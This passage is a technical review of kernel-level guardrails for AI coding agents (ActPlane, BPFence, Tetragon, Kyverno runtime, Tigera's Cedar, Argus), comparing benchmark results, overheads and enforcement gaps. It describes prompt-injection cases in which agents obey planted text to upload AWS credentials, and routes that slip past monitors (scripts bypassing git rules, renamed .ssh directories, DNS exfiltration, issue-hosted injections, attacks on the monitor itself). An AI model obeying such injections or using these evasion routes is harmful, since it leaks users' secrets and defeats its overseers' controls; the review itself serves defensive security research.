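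ActPlane requires Linux 5.8 or later. Loading it requires root, or both CAP_BPF and CAP_SYS_ADMIN, so it can't be used on services like Fargate. It then runs the agent as an ordinary user.

### Rules that an agent can tighten but not loosen

Since many policies depend on the task, Zheng and colleagues let agents add rules while they work. For example, an agent that delegates documentation work to a sub-agent might let it write only in the docs folder.

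In ActPlane, a policy domain is the set of rules for a process and everything it starts. A child domain inherits all of its parent's rules and can add more, but it cannot remove or weaken inherited ones. Kernel code checks each change to a domain's rules before it takes effect, so the harness does not have to be trustworthy.

An agent could also get around the company's rule without editing it, by creating a new label that satisfies the rule's exception. ActPlane's checker rejects such changes. Only the author of a rule can switch it off or clear its labels.

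A request for less access hardly needs a reviewer, unlike the requests for more access that go through OpenShell's policy advisor. An agent that asks for less access can at worst obstruct its own work and that of its sub-agents. ActPlane's prototype does not yet support everything at runtime, and Zheng and colleagues leave fuller support for order rules to future work.

### The test on 190 traces

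Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three application-layer guardrails on 38 of the 607 policies. For each policy, a Codex agent wrote five traces, which are records of realistic coding work. Two complied with the policy but came close to breaking it. The other three broke it through a direct tool call, a script, or a file hidden behind a harmless-looking command. This gave 76 compliant traces and 114 violations. The researchers replayed each trace and let the tested agent, running the model Qwen3.6-27B, continue for up to five more steps.

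A language model then judged the outcomes. For a compliant trace, the guardrail had to not intervene. For a violation, it had to intervene and the agent had to learn of the problem, so that the agent could work towards complying. A notification could therefore count as a success even if the forbidden action had already happened.

| System | Violations handled correctly (of 114) | Compliant traces handled wrongly (of 76) | Correct overall |
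|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter: a language model judges each tool call | 44 | 28 | 48.4% |
| Fixed patterns for tool calls | 38 | 28 | 45.3% |
| FIDES: information-flow labels in the harness | 41 | 24 | 48.9% |
| ActPlane without explanations | 27 | 1 | 53.7% |
| ActPlane | 86 | 18 | 75.8% |

A guardrail that did nothing would have been correct on the 76 compliant traces and scored 40%. The three application-layer systems scored only 5 to 9 points higher.

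All the systems did about equally well on compliant traces and direct violations. ActPlane did better than the others when the agent used a script, and the application-layer guardrails caught almost nothing when the violation was in a hidden file. This is good evidence that kernel enforcement covers routes that tool-call checks miss. The size of ActPlane's lead is less informative, because the test was designed so that two thirds of the violations took such routes, and it does not measure how often real agents do. ActPlane also led with a second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it scored 77.4%.

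The comparison is also rather unfair to FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues designed to stop prompt injection (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). With suitable policies, it stopped every such attack in the AgentDojo benchmark. FIDES labels each piece of data that enters the agent's conversation as confidential or public, and as trusted or untrusted. If a stranger's email contains instructions to forward the user's messages, FIDES marks it as untrusted and refuses to send anything to an outside address while that text is in the model's context. It can also store the email in a variable that the main model doesn't read, so the rest of the task can continue.

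ActPlane cannot make distinctions this fine because the whole conversation sits inside the harness, a single process with a single set of labels. A company worried about malicious emails would probably get more from FIDES, and one worried about what scripts do to its repository would get more from ActPlane.

### The cost in false alarms

ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant traces, or 24%. Without explanations, the same engine did so only once. In 17 of the 18 cases, the rule was too broad and matched a permitted action. The compliant traces were deliberately close to the boundary, so false alarms should be rarer in everyday work. But an agent that is regularly corrected for permitted actions will waste time.

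The version without explanations probably looks better here than it should. The judge counted any warning on a compliant trace as an error, and most of the rules that Codex wrote for the full set of policies only notify. When such a rule matches by mistake and the agent receives no message, the match has no effect on the agent. The rules may well have matched just as often in both versions.

Rules that were too narrow caused the opposite error. Zheng and colleagues gave the translating model the evidence from the 28 violations that ActPlane had handled wrongly and let it revise the rules once. ActPlane then handled 26 of the 28 violations correctly. This shows that bad rules are easy to fix once someone has found the mistake. The researchers reran only those 28 traces, so they didn't test whether the revised rules would catch new violations or cause more false alarms.

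### What an explanation adds

ActPlane detected about three quarters of the violations whether or not the agent received an explanation. After detection, the agent moved towards compliance in 86 of 88 cases when it was given the reason, but in only 27 of 86 when it wasn't. Some of this gap may again come from notifications, which have no effect if they don't reach the agent. But a bare "permission denied" isn't enough for many agents to work out what to do.

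Zheng, Long and colleagues isolated the effect of the message more carefully. They blocked an agent's database change in cases where any retry would be unsafe, and varied only what the agent received:

| What the agent received | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| The record's version has changed, plus a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
| The record's version has changed, plus its current state | 26.6% |
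| A required condition failed, plus the current state | 5.2% |
| Which condition failed, and the value that caused it | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from reporting the current state and making clear that a condition had failed. Naming the condition added only 3.6 points. The models tested were small, and stronger ones may need less guidance.

Explaining a refusal does not necessarily help an agent complete its task. When Sankar and colleagues changed their refusal messages to name the broken rule and give a hint, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, and the number of times agents recovered from a refusal rose from 34 to 48. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which was not statistically significant, and it fell for the largest of the five models.

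*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents cope when nobody explains the limits on them. In the study, 12 coding agents attempted 89 tasks under strict Linux limits on files, network access and privileges, which they discovered only through ordinary runtime errors. Success rates were 7.1 to 18.3 points lower than in an open environment, and the cost per task was 16% to 167% higher. The agents mostly kept going until they ran out of time or produced a wrong answer, and seldom gave up early. The limits made seven of the tasks impossible, which could account for up to 7.9 points of the drop in success rates. No group received explanations, so the study can't show how much explanations would have helped.

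A detailed refusal could help an attacker find a way around the rule, but the limited evidence so far is encouraging. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of refusal on 70 cases for a system that checks tool calls. Agents that received the full reason recovered in 50% of cases, the best result, and no attack succeeded. In ActPlane, whoever writes a rule also writes its explanation in advance, so an injected prompt cannot change the text. An attacker could still use the prompt to tell the agent to look for another route, using the explanation to see what to avoid.

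ActPlane delivers its explanations through hooks in the harness (Claude Code or Codex). If the harness has no such hook, or a bug breaks the hook, the kernel still enforces the rule, but the agent would get no explanation, much as in the test without explanations.

### Unsafe requests and longer coding tasks

Zheng and colleagues also ran ActPlane on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 workplace tasks with unsafe side effects, such as wiping a system's configuration or stealing credentials. Before each task, GPT-5.5 wrote rules based only on the task description. Another system, Argus, also derives an agent's permissions from the user's request.

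The agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks without ActPlane and in 28 of those with it, a reduction of 74%. ActPlane's rules also fired on 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it, usually because a harmless operation was close to a forbidden one.

The 74% applies to harm that is recognisable from the request. If a user asks an agent to copy the company's SSH keys, a model can forbid access to the keys before the agent starts. If the user asks for a summary of a web page that contains an instruction to copy the keys, the model has no reason, based on the request, to write that rule. A company would need standing rules about its keys to cover that case.

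The coding results are weaker evidence. OctoBench has 217 tasks, and the researchers chose the 21 with instructions that ActPlane could enforce. ActPlane raised the score for following the user's request by 9.9 points and the score for implementation and testing by 9.7 points. The score for compliance, which ActPlane is meant to improve, rose by only 2.8 points. So few tasks, selected because they suited the system, provide little evidence about coding agents in general, but the results do suggest that the rules didn't interfere with the work.

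### How much it slows the machine

With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9% to the time needed to replay an agent's tool actions and 6.5% to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel, a task that starts many processes and opens many files. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%.

Opening a file took 0.58 microseconds without ActPlane and 13.4 with 100 rules, about 23 times as long. At that rate, a build that opened 100,000 files would use about 1.3 seconds more processor time. A single reply from a language model takes 2 to 10 seconds, so few people would notice the difference in an agent's session. No rule fired in any of these measurements, so they don't include the time an agent spends recovering from a refusal. That probably adds more delay, especially if the refusal was a mistake.

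### What ActPlane misses

The 28 unsafe tasks that got past ActPlane illustrate its limits. In some of them, the harm was in a chat message. An agent makes the same system calls whether it writes a colleague an abusive message or a polite one.

In other cases, the agent caused harm through what it wrote to a file. ActPlane can forbid writes to payroll.csv or make them conditional on an earlier step, but it cannot check whether the salaries written there are correct.

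A third group involved services running in other containers. The agent uploaded a file to a storage server or changed a database, and the change happened inside the service, where ActPlane had no hook for it. In these cases GPT-5.5 had written a rule against the right kind of harm, but the agent caused that harm by a route the rule did not cover. As with a cloud storage bucket, the service's own permissions have to limit such actions.

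The commit rule also has the usual weakness of rules that name a program. A short Python script can use a software library to create a commit without starting git, and the rule would not match it. A rule on changes to the files where git records its branches would cover both methods, but it would also match some harmless operations, such as creating a new branch. Whoever writes the rule would have to decide whether the wider coverage is worth the extra false alarms.

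## Which written policies BPFence can enforce in the kernel

Suppose a company's written policy is that agents must not send order records outside the company. The kernel cannot run that sentence, so an engineer first has to turn it into a rule, for example that a process which has opened a file under /srv/prod/orders may not connect to an outside address. A compiler then turns the rule into eBPF programs, and a loader attaches them to the kernel. The engineer may overlook a route to the files, the compiler may have a bug, or the loader may attach a program at a point where it can only report what happened.

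An auditor usually starts with the written policy, because it is the part people can read. The policy is evidence only of what the company wanted. To conclude that agents could not send the records, the auditor also needs evidence about the rule, the compiled programs and the machines they ran on.

BPFence, a research system by Galletta, deals with the middle of this chain. It gives each rule an exact mathematical meaning, refuses to compile rules that it cannot enforce, and comes with a proof about part of the translation. Galletta criticizes Falco and Tetragon because only their own code defines what their rules mean, so there is no separate definition to check the code against.

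### Controllable and observable events

BPFence sorts events by where its programs attach to the kernel. An event is controllable if BPFence receives it through an LSM hook, where a program can refuse the operation. It is merely observable if it comes from a tracepoint or a kprobe (a probe on an internal kernel function), where a BPFence program can only report it.

BPFence's standard library defines 14 events, such as opening a file, connecting to an address and starting a program. All are controllable except clone, the creation of a new process.

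Every policy also names an action: alert, deny or kill. Before compiling a policy, BPFence checks the action against whatever could break the rule, much as a programming language checks that nobody adds a number to a date:

| What breaks the rule | Actions the compiler accepts |
|---|---|
| A controllable event | Alert, deny or kill |
| An observable event | Alert |
| A missed deadline | Alert |

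A tool may be able to control an event on one machine but only observe it on another that lacks the hook. In that case AegisBPF, another eBPF tool, falls back to audit-only mode, according to its entry with OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. With BPFence, somebody has to change the action to "alert" in the policy, where an auditor can find the change.

### A rule that compiles and a rule that does not

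In Galletta's main example, an attacker has broken into one machine and uses its SSH keys to log in to others. BPFence kills a process that opens a file in a .ssh directory, then connects to port 22 (the usual port for SSH), then starts another program. Each step is common on its own. All three events have LSM hooks, so the compiler accepts "kill".

Suppose the company wants to stop a runaway agent from creating more than 100 processes a second, and writes a rule with the action "deny". The compiler rejects the rule because BPFence can observe clone calls but not block them, though it would accept the same rule with "alert". Linux may still have another way to enforce a policy that the compiler rejects. In this case, the company can use a control group to set a hard limit on the number of processes.

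The kernel cannot directly enforce a rule that requires an agent to act by a deadline, because the agent breaks the rule by doing nothing, which leaves no operation to refuse. For example, a rule might require an agent to run a validation script within a minute of editing a configuration file. An engineer can often rewrite such a rule as a prohibition, in this case by forbidding the agent from restarting the service until it has run the script.

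Adding a deadline to the SSH policy would make the compiler reject "kill" for the whole policy, so the deadline is better kept in a separate policy.

### From the rule to a running monitor

The meaning of a BPFence rule depends on a trace, a list of events in the order they happened. Each event has a type, a time and details such as a file path. If K stands for opening a file in .ssh, C for connecting to port 22 and E for starting a program, the SSH rule becomes this formula:

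`always not ( once( once(K) and C ) and E )`

"Once" means "at some point so far", so the inner "once" requires the process to have opened the key file by the time it connects. The formula's verdict on any trace is ok, violated or (for rules with deadlines) pending. No later event can undo a violation.

BPFence then builds a monitor, a small machine that updates its state after each event and so does not have to store the trace. For the SSH rule, the states are:

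```
Start
  | opens a file in .ssh
Key read
  | connects to port 22
Connected
  | starts a program
Violated
```

Any other event leaves the state unchanged. A process that connects before opening the key only reaches "Key read", and has to connect again to reach "Connected".

The compiler turns this monitor into three eBPF programs, one per hook, which share a table in the kernel. When process 4121 opens a key, the program at the file hook sets a flag for 4121. When the process connects to port 22, the program at the network hook finds that flag and sets another. If 4121 then starts a program, the third eBPF program finds the second flag and sends the kill signal. BPFence clears the flags when the process exits, so a later process with the same number does not inherit them. The generated code has no loops, which helps it pass the kernel's verifier.

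The policy language calls the first event "read", but the kernel runs the hook when a process opens a file, so a process that inherits an open file can read it without triggering the rule.

### Whose history counts

The flags in this example belong to one process, but an agent's harness usually starts a new process for each command. Suppose an agent prints the order records with cat and uploads them with curl a minute later. The flags for cat disappear when it exits, and curl starts with none set. The upload therefore doesn't break the rule, although it would if a single Python script did both steps.

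BPFence passes a process's history to its children, but curl is not a child of cat, so it does not inherit cat's history. The policy could instead keep one history for the whole container. Then curl's connection would break the rule, but so would every other outside connection from the container, including the harness's connection to its model if the harness runs there too. ActPlane's labels, which follow data through files, have much the same problem with the harness.

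Once set, BPFence's history flags also stay on for the life of the process or container. A rule can require that the tests have run at some point, but the core language cannot require that they have run since the last edit.

### What the proof covers

Galletta proves that the monitor raises no false alarms and misses no violations. A false alarm here means acting against a process that did not break the rule as written, so BPFence will still kill processes doing legitimate work if the rule is too broad. The proof that it misses no violations assumes that every relevant event reaches the monitor and, for deadlines, that some event arrives after the deadline.

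The proofs relate the formula to the abstract monitor but don't cover the eBPF programs, so Galletta's phrase "provably correct compilation to in-kernel monitors" overstates the result. The compiler, the loader, the kernel, the eBPF verifier and the hardware are all in the trusted computing base. The compiler is about 7,000 lines of code, and the program that loads and manages the monitors is about 2,000. Galletta developed this prototype with Claude Code, then inspected and tested the generated code by hand. The proofs are on paper, and a machine-checked version is future work.

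Galletta's pseudocode for the generated programs shows why the last step matters. Suppose a rule requires a process to close every file within five seconds of opening it. The abstract monitor gives each open file its own deadline, but the pseudocode stores only one deadline per process for the rule. If a process opens a.txt and then b.txt, the second deadline replaces the first, and the process could then leave a.txt open indefinitely without causing an alert.

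Rules that count events have their own compilation scheme, which the proofs do not cover. Galletta describes the count as a sliding window, but the counter resets when each window expires. With a limit of 100 new processes a second, a process could create nearly 200 in a fraction of a second without exceeding the limit, half just before the reset and half just after.

The threat model also assumes that the attacker does not try to evade the policy. The prototype can still recognise a file under a new name, but only where the policy gives a literal path. The SSH rule uses wildcards, so an attacker might get around it by renaming the .ssh directory first.

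### The seven case studies

For each of seven policies, Galletta ran one program that imitated an attack and one that did something similar but harmless. BPFence responded correctly to all 14 programs.

| Behaviour the policy targets | Motivating attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A server starts a shell, which then runs programs, connects out or changes configuration | Log4Shell | Killed |
| A process creates others, or opens connections, too quickly | Fork bomb | Alerted |
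| Data passes from a high-security container to a low-security one | A container escape, CVE-2024-21626 | Denied |
| A process reads a sensitive file and then connects out | Equifax breach, 2017 | Denied |
| A process reads an SSH key, connects to port 22 and starts a program | Movement between machines | Killed |
| A process starts a shell, then tries to make its access permanent | Attacks that survive a restart | Killed |
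| An unauthorised program writes to a protected file | Dirty Pipe | Denied |

These tests are good evidence that the compiled rules work on the patterns they describe, but much weaker evidence that the rules would stop the attacks, because Galletta's programs reproduced the patterns rather than the original exploits. In the SSH case, the attacker's last step is to run a command on another machine, whose kernel handles it. BPFence checks only for programs that the process starts locally, so an attacker who runs the command with the ordinary ssh client may never break the rule.

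Dirty Pipe is similar. The real exploit opens the protected file only for reading and changes its contents through a flaw in how the kernel handles pipes, so a rule about writing to that file would probably never match.

Six other cases in the published code use public exploits for kernel flaws that developers have since fixed, so they are closer to real attacks. One policy covers two flaws in different parts of the kernel, because both attacks set up an unusual cryptographic socket and then run a program with raised privileges. A policy like this could be useful while a company waits to install a patch.

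### Four rules from Falco and Tetragon

Galletta also rewrote four published rules in BPFence's language:

| Original rule | Lines in the original | Lines in BPFence |
|---|---|---|
| Falco: an untrusted program reads a sensitive file | 35 | 16 |
| Falco: a program writes to a system program directory | 19 | 16 |
| Tetragon: a process loads a kernel module | 50 | 7 |
| Tetragon: a process mounts a filesystem | 12 | 11 |

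The original Falco rules only report a match, but the BPFence versions block the action. A mistaken match that once produced an unnecessary alert can therefore stop a program from working. A company that converts its alerts this way should expect to learn from such failures how many of the alerts were false.

Tetragon can block too, so the more important difference is that BPFence can base a decision on what a process did earlier. By Galletta's account, a Falco or Tetragon rule can use only the details of the current event. BPFence can, for example, deny outgoing connections only to processes that have already started a shell. However, Tetragon can test a single bit in a system call's options and filter by the caller's privileges, and BPFence can't yet do either.

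### How much BPFence slows the machine

Opening and closing a file took 1,318 nanoseconds without BPFence. A policy with one clause added 240 nanoseconds (18%), and one with 20 clauses added 295. History conditions added more time, with ten adding 432 nanoseconds (33%). Working out the file's path took about 70% of the time added by the one-clause policy. For processes outside the policy's scope, BPFence added 61 nanoseconds.

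As with ActPlane, the delay is small in absolute terms. With ten history conditions, opening files 100,000 times would take about 0.04 seconds longer. The nginx web server handled 5.5% fewer requests per second with two of the case-study policies loaded. Galletta ran all the tests on one laptop, and no rule fired during the nginx test.

### Tetragon's rules about single events

A Tetragon rule names a kernel function, sets conditions on its arguments and specifies an action. An example in Tetragon's documentation uses fd_install, the function that gives a process its handle on an opened file, and kills any process that opens /tmp/tetragon. Tetragon can generally override results only for system calls and security checks, and fd_install is neither. The rule kills the process after the kernel has opened the file and may have created it. BPFence would treat this event as observable and refuse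 to compile a "kill" rule for it.

Tetragon's documentation recommends combining the kill signal with an override to ensure that an operation does not complete. Galletta's pseudocode for "kill" shows only the signal, so "deny" seems safer for a write or a connection.

Cisco (2025), which builds Tetragon into its commercial products, advertises that it blocks malicious activity in the kernel, but whether it does depends on the rule. In Tetragon's *Policy Enforcement*, a guide with sample policies, the enforcing version of a file policy differs from the observing version only by a block of text that makes Tetragon kill the program and return an error, so an auditor should look for that block.

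### Kyverno policies at runtime

Kyverno is an admission controller, which checks the configuration of a Kubernetes pod before the pod starts. CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kyverno, announced that the project had reached its top maturity level in *Kyverno reaches graduation after demonstrating broad enterprise adoption* (2026). Admission control can reject a pod that asks for too many privileges, but it cannot control what an agent does after the pod starts.

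Nirmata, the company that created Kyverno, now promotes applying the same style of policy in the kernel. *Introducing Nirmata Runtime for Kyverno* (Bugwadia, 2026) describes rules for starting programs, opening files, connecting to addresses and using network protocols. Domain-name lookups are reported but not blocked. Policies start in monitor mode and block nothing until somebody changes the setting.

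Nirmata's chief executive, Bugwadia, claims that attackers have no gap to exploit between decision and enforcement. That is plausible for rules at LSM hooks, but even a correct hook won't block access if the rule fails to match. The sample policy for agents denies access to the Kubernetes token at its usual path, but BPFence matches the path after the kernel has resolved it. Kubernetes normally provides this token through symbolic links, so the resolved path differs from the one in the policy. Unless Nirmata's software allows for this, the agent can read the token. A customer can check in a minute by trying to read the token from inside the pod.

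The same policy is meant to let the agent reach only an internal model gateway, but it also allows lookups through the cluster's name server. If that server forwards lookups outside the cluster, an agent can leak small amounts of data by encoding it in the names it looks up under an attacker's domain.

After the kernel denies an action, a separate program works out which policy caused the denial, which should help auditors. If the program cannot identify the policy, it counts and logs the gap so that a missing explanation is not mistaken for an absence of denials.

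CNCF's *Extending Kubernetes policy enforcement to runtime security for AI workloads* (2026) opens with the same words as Nirmata's announcement, so it is not independent support for these claims. Kyverno's maturity level does not apply to the runtime product, whose policy format is still labeled alpha.

Kubewarden, another admission controller, made a similar move in November. Čermák and Krug (2026), in *Kubewarden is expanding into runtime security*, describe a tool that watches which programs a container runs, proposes an allowlist and later blocks everything else. This suits a web server that does the same thing every day, but an agent may need a new program for each task. Anything harmful the agent runs while the tool is watching could also end up on the proposed allowlist.

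### One Cedar policy for the gateway and the kernel

Tigera's *Multi-Layer Policy for Securing AI Agents* describes using Cedar, an open-source policy language, at a gateway that handles tool calls, and translating Cedar into eBPF for the kernel, so that Tigera can write policies once and enforce them in both places. One sample rule lets finance agents use read-only tools if their risk level is low and the task has passed through at most three delegations. The kernel has no information about delegations, so the gateway has to enforce this rule. Another sample rule limits an agent to certain files and network hosts, and Tigera compiles that kind of rule for the kernel.

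Tigera claims that "the policy you wrote is the policy that gets enforced everywhere", but concedes that only some Cedar policies compile. A shared language makes policies easier to review and should reduce the risk that two teams write contradictory ones, but it does not guarantee that a compiled policy keeps its original meaning. For example, Cedar rules can name hosts, but the kernel connects to numerical addresses, so something has to keep each host's list of addresses up to date.

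Tigera's sample policy could have different effects at the gateway and in the kernel. It forbids all network connections except those to approved hosts. In standard Cedar, a request also needs a rule that permits it, and an exception to a "forbid" rule does not count as permission, so the sample, taken literally, blocks the approved hosts too. If the kernel version allowed everything that no rule forbids, the same text would allow connections to those hosts. Tigera presents the sample as a conceptual example, and a real policy would presumably include the missing rule.

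## How Argus derives permissions from the user's request

Most of the kernel rules described so far are set before the agent gets its task. They work well for fixed restrictions, such as keeping every agent out of /srv/prod, but badly for a request like "fix the failing test", because nobody can list in advance every file the agent will edit, package it will install and host it will contact.

Two experiments show how much ordinary work a fixed list can block. In *AgentBouncer*, Joos and Pradel (2026) gave a coding agent 60 general permissions, such as running system programs, and refused everything else. All 340 attacks failed, but the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 73% to 8%. This case is extreme because the list did not let the agent write to its own repository, which any administrator would have allowed. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested a more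 realistic policy of trusted sources and destinations. When their system refused everything the policy did not cover, the agent completed 42.7% of its tasks, about half as many as usual.

*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar et al., 2026) describes Argus, a research system that derives the missing permissions from the user's request. The idea that a program should get only the permissions its current task needs dates from 1975. Companies settled for permissions based on job role because nobody could set up an employee's accounts again for every task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when the task starts.

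### From a request to a list of rights

To find out what the user asked for, Argus first attaches an eBPF program to the function that encrypts the harness's network traffic, and copies each request to the model before encryption. (*AgentSight* (2025) uses the same technique to observe agents without blocking them.) Each message in the request has a label that attributes it to the system, the user or the model. The "user" label doesn't prove that the user wrote the message, because a harness may also put tool output under it, including text from web pages. Argus therefore accepts a message only if the same text reached the harness through its command line, its terminal or a local socket that the administrator has configured.

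A language model then reads only the accepted text and lists the files and hosts in it. For each file, it also lists the rights the user asked for (read, modify or delete). A privileged background program, the daemon, removes any file or host that does not appear word for word in the request, and any right to modify or delete that the model cannot support with a quote from the user.

Without asking, the agent may read and modify everything in its working directory and delete files it created there. The administrator can add cache directories and hosts, such as the Python package registry pypi.org, to these defaults.

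The quotation check stops the model from inventing a file, but it can't confirm that the model interpreted the sentence correctly. "Do not delete orders.csv" contains the words "delete orders.csv", and only the model's instructions tell it not to include the right to delete the file. Argus also has no way to store a prohibition. If the user writes "fix the failing test but don't edit config.yaml", the agent can still edit config.yaml, because the rights on the working directory cover it.

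Deriving permissions from the user's request improves on a fixed rule. Argus produces different permissions for "Delete last year's orders from /srv/prod, we have a backup" and "free some disk space", although the system calls that follow may be identical. The permissions are still crude because a right on a directory covers everything beneath it. An agent asked to delete last year's orders could also delete this year's.

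### "Fix the failing test", call by call

In Kashyap and colleagues' example, the user asks the agent to "Fix the failing test in ~/proj". One of the files the agent reads contains injected text that tells it to upload an AWS credential to an outside host. The agent obeys, and its processes make these requests:

| Process | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| python | Reads src/test_app.py | Allowed |
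| python | Writes src/app.py | Allowed, because it is inside the project |
| pip | Connects to pypi.org | Allowed, because it is on the administrator's list |
| cat | Reads ~/.aws/credentials | Allowed, but cat is now tainted |
| curl | Receives cat's output through a pipe | Allowed, but curl is now tainted |
| curl | Connects to the outside host | Held |

The kernel checks ordinary operations without leaving kernel space. The daemon has already stored the agent's rights in eBPF maps, and a program at each LSM hook looks up the file or address there. The maps list files by inode number, which stays the same whatever the file is called, so the agent can't get around a rule by renaming a file or linking to it.

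Argus holds only operations with effects outside the agent's processes and workspace, such as sending data or changing outside files, and deletions of files that existed before the session. It does not hold reads, even of credentials. It uses taint, which spreads much as ActPlane's labels do, to connect a harmless-looking read to a later upload.

A tainted process also loses automatic access to the hosts on the administrator's list. If curl had tried to send the credential to pypi.org, Argus would have held that connection too. This rule is a sensible answer to Anthropic's problem with Cowork, where data left through an approved destination.

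Once curl's connection is on hold, the daemon checks it in three layers. Layer 1 compares the destination with the names in the user's request and finds no mention of this host. Layer 2 resolves names to actual files and addresses and checks again, in case the agent only wrote the names differently, but also finds no match. Layer 3, a second language model called the auditor, judges that uploading an unmentioned credential does not fit the task.

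The daemon then kills curl and anything curl has started. The agent keeps running with its context intact and can go back to the failing test. After ten such interventions, Argus ends the session, which limits repeated attempts to carry out an injected instruction.

According to the paper, the agent receives structured feedback, but the mechanism it describes returns only the killed command's exit status. That hardly matters after an attack, since the agent didn't need the upload for its task. But after a false alarm, the agent needs another way to do its work, and ActPlane's tests suggest that a bare error gives many agents too little information to find one.

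### How Argus holds an operation

An LSM hook normally has to return a decision immediately, and an eBPF program can't wait for a language model, so Argus pauses the process. The program at the hook sends curl a stop signal and returns a special error code that makes the kernel repeat the call later. If the daemon approves the connection, it records a permission and wakes curl. The kernel then repeats the call, and this time the hook finds the permission. If the daemon refuses, it kills curl before it connects.

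A missing answer counts as a refusal. If the daemon crashes, held processes stay stopped, which is safe, but someone would then have to deal with the frozen agent.

Joos and Pradel's tests show the difference between holding an operation and reacting to it. They tested AgentSentinel, which watches events and kills a process when a language model flags a problem. In 24 of the 340 attacks, AgentSentinel killed the process after the attack had taken full effect, and in another 37 it did so after the attack had partly succeeded.

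Seccomp can also pause a system call and pass it to a supervising program before the kernel carries it out. AgentBouncer works this way. The supervisor can read a path or address from the process's memory, but the process could change it after the check, which is called a time-of-check to time-of-use attack. *Sandlock* (2026) prevents this for connections by copying the address, checking the copy and making the connection itself. Argus doesn't need to do this because an LSM hook receives the kernel's own copy of the address.

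Hempel and colleagues' system, Kairos, lets the agent keep working while a decision is pending. It runs the agent in a microVM and applies uncertain file changes to a temporary copy. For example, text on a web page might lead the agent to install a Git hook, a script that runs at every commit. Many projects use such hooks, so installing one isn't proof of an attack. Kairos can wait until the hook runs and tries to send out a private key, and then discard the change. On AgentDojo, it cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7% without reducing the number of tasks completed.

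### Where the fixed rules end

In the credential example, the first two layers established only that no rule allowed the connection, and the auditor then refused it. The kernel makes curl wait for the auditor's verdict but can't ensure that the verdict is right. If the auditor had approved the connection with a confidence of at least 0.7, curl would have sent the credential.

The auditor receives the user's request, the operation, the chain of processes behind it and a list of sensitive files those processes have read. File names and command lines can contain the attacker's text, so the auditor is instructed to treat any commands in them as evidence of an attack. Kashyap and colleagues don't assume it will always judge correctly. They describe a test of confidence thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9 but report no results, so there is little reason to think 0.7 is the best threshold.

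In the cleanup.py example, march.db lies outside the working directory, so Argus would hold the deletion and ask the auditor. Deleting production data would free disk space, which is what the user asked for, but a cautious model would probably still refuse because it is given the actual path. A Landlock rule would have blocked the deletion without requiring a judgment.

Argus also ignores what the agent says. A model tends to repeat names it has read in injected text, so counting its words as permission would let the attacker approve the attack. The drawback is that short replies lose their context. If the agent asks "Shall I delete the old backups?" and the user types "yes", the request contains no file name or mention of deletion, and the auditor has to judge the deletion without the agent's question.

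Some requests don't include the name that the permission depends on. In the main example of *Trident* (2026), a user asks an agent to make a payment, and only an email identifies the payee. Before the agent reads the email, Trident uses a template to fix the form of the permission, such as one payment, up to a set amount, to a vendor already on file. Argus would leave an unnamed destination to its auditor.

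A company can avoid relying on the model's judgment by having a person set the permissions for each task. In *ContractWarden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026), that person chooses one of three settings for every listed file or directory: allow, deny, or allow but block network access for anything that has read it. The kernel enforces these choices without an auditor, and the system passed all 570 runs of its 19 security tests. File operations took 12% to 13% longer in a virtual machine and 36% to 62% longer on a physical one. Setting permissions by hand suits a task that involves payroll, but it would probably cause approval fatigue with dozens of small coding tasks a day.

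### A host is a broad permission

If the user names a host, Argus lets the agent send anything to it. Argus also shortens web addresses to their hosts, so a request to "fix the bug in github.com/acme/shop/issues/12" lets the agent send data to all of GitHub. Suppose the issue contains an injected instruction to push the AWS credential to an attacker's repository. By the paper's description, the kernel would allow the connection without consulting the auditor, even from a tainted process, because tainted processes may still connect to hosts from the request. This is a serious gap because repository issues are one of the most common places to plant such instructions.

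A check at the level of tool calls can be narrower. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes one that lets each source of text fill in only certain parts of an action. A PDF may supply the text of a GitHub issue, but only the user may supply the repository's name. A fixed program checks this before the call runs. It accepted no unsafe action in 3,746 security-sensitive events replayed from other benchmarks, though the researchers haven't yet tested it against live attacks or measured the delay it adds.

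Argus also can't stop an agent from doing harm with the rights it has been granted. For example, an injected instruction could get the agent to add a back door to src/app.py, because the agent needs the right to modify the project to fix the test.

### The ORBIT benchmark

Kashyap and colleagues built their own benchmark, ORBIT, because most existing benchmarks simulate tool calls and so produce no system calls for a kernel defence to check. ORBIT's agents run real shell commands. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) had already run live agents on a real virtual machine, but ORBIT also records the system calls. Each successful attack leaves a specific trace, such as a marker file or a network request, and ORBIT checks for that trace instead of relying on Argus's alerts.

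The researchers tested 126 attack scenarios, in nine groups, and 43 benign ones. They ran each scenario five times with each of four models and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once. This is a strict standard, because an attack with a 10% chance of working on each attempt would count as successful about 41% of the time.

Argus "defended" between 61.1% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model, with a mean of 74.1%. Task completion fell by 0.7 percentage points on average. Alerts went off in 27.9% of benign scenarios with GLM-5.2, 4.7% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and none with GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.7.

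The overall attack rates do not all cover the same scenarios. In 15 of the 126 scenarios, the attack tried to disable the monitor itself, and none of these attacks succeeded. Nearly all the rates exclude these 15 scenarios, but the 61.1% for GPT-5.1 includes them. On the remaining 111, GPT-5.1's rate is 55.9%, and the mean across the four models drops to about 73%.

The utility figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. GPT-5.1 failed two tasks both with and without Argus, and its completion rate fell from 98.4% to 98.2% only because the total number of tasks changed. Across all four models, agents failed 11 of 504 tasks with Argus and 8 without it. All of these runs included an attack, although the paper's conclusion calls them benign. Its detailed results do not give task completion on benign runs under Argus.

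### How much of the protection comes from Argus

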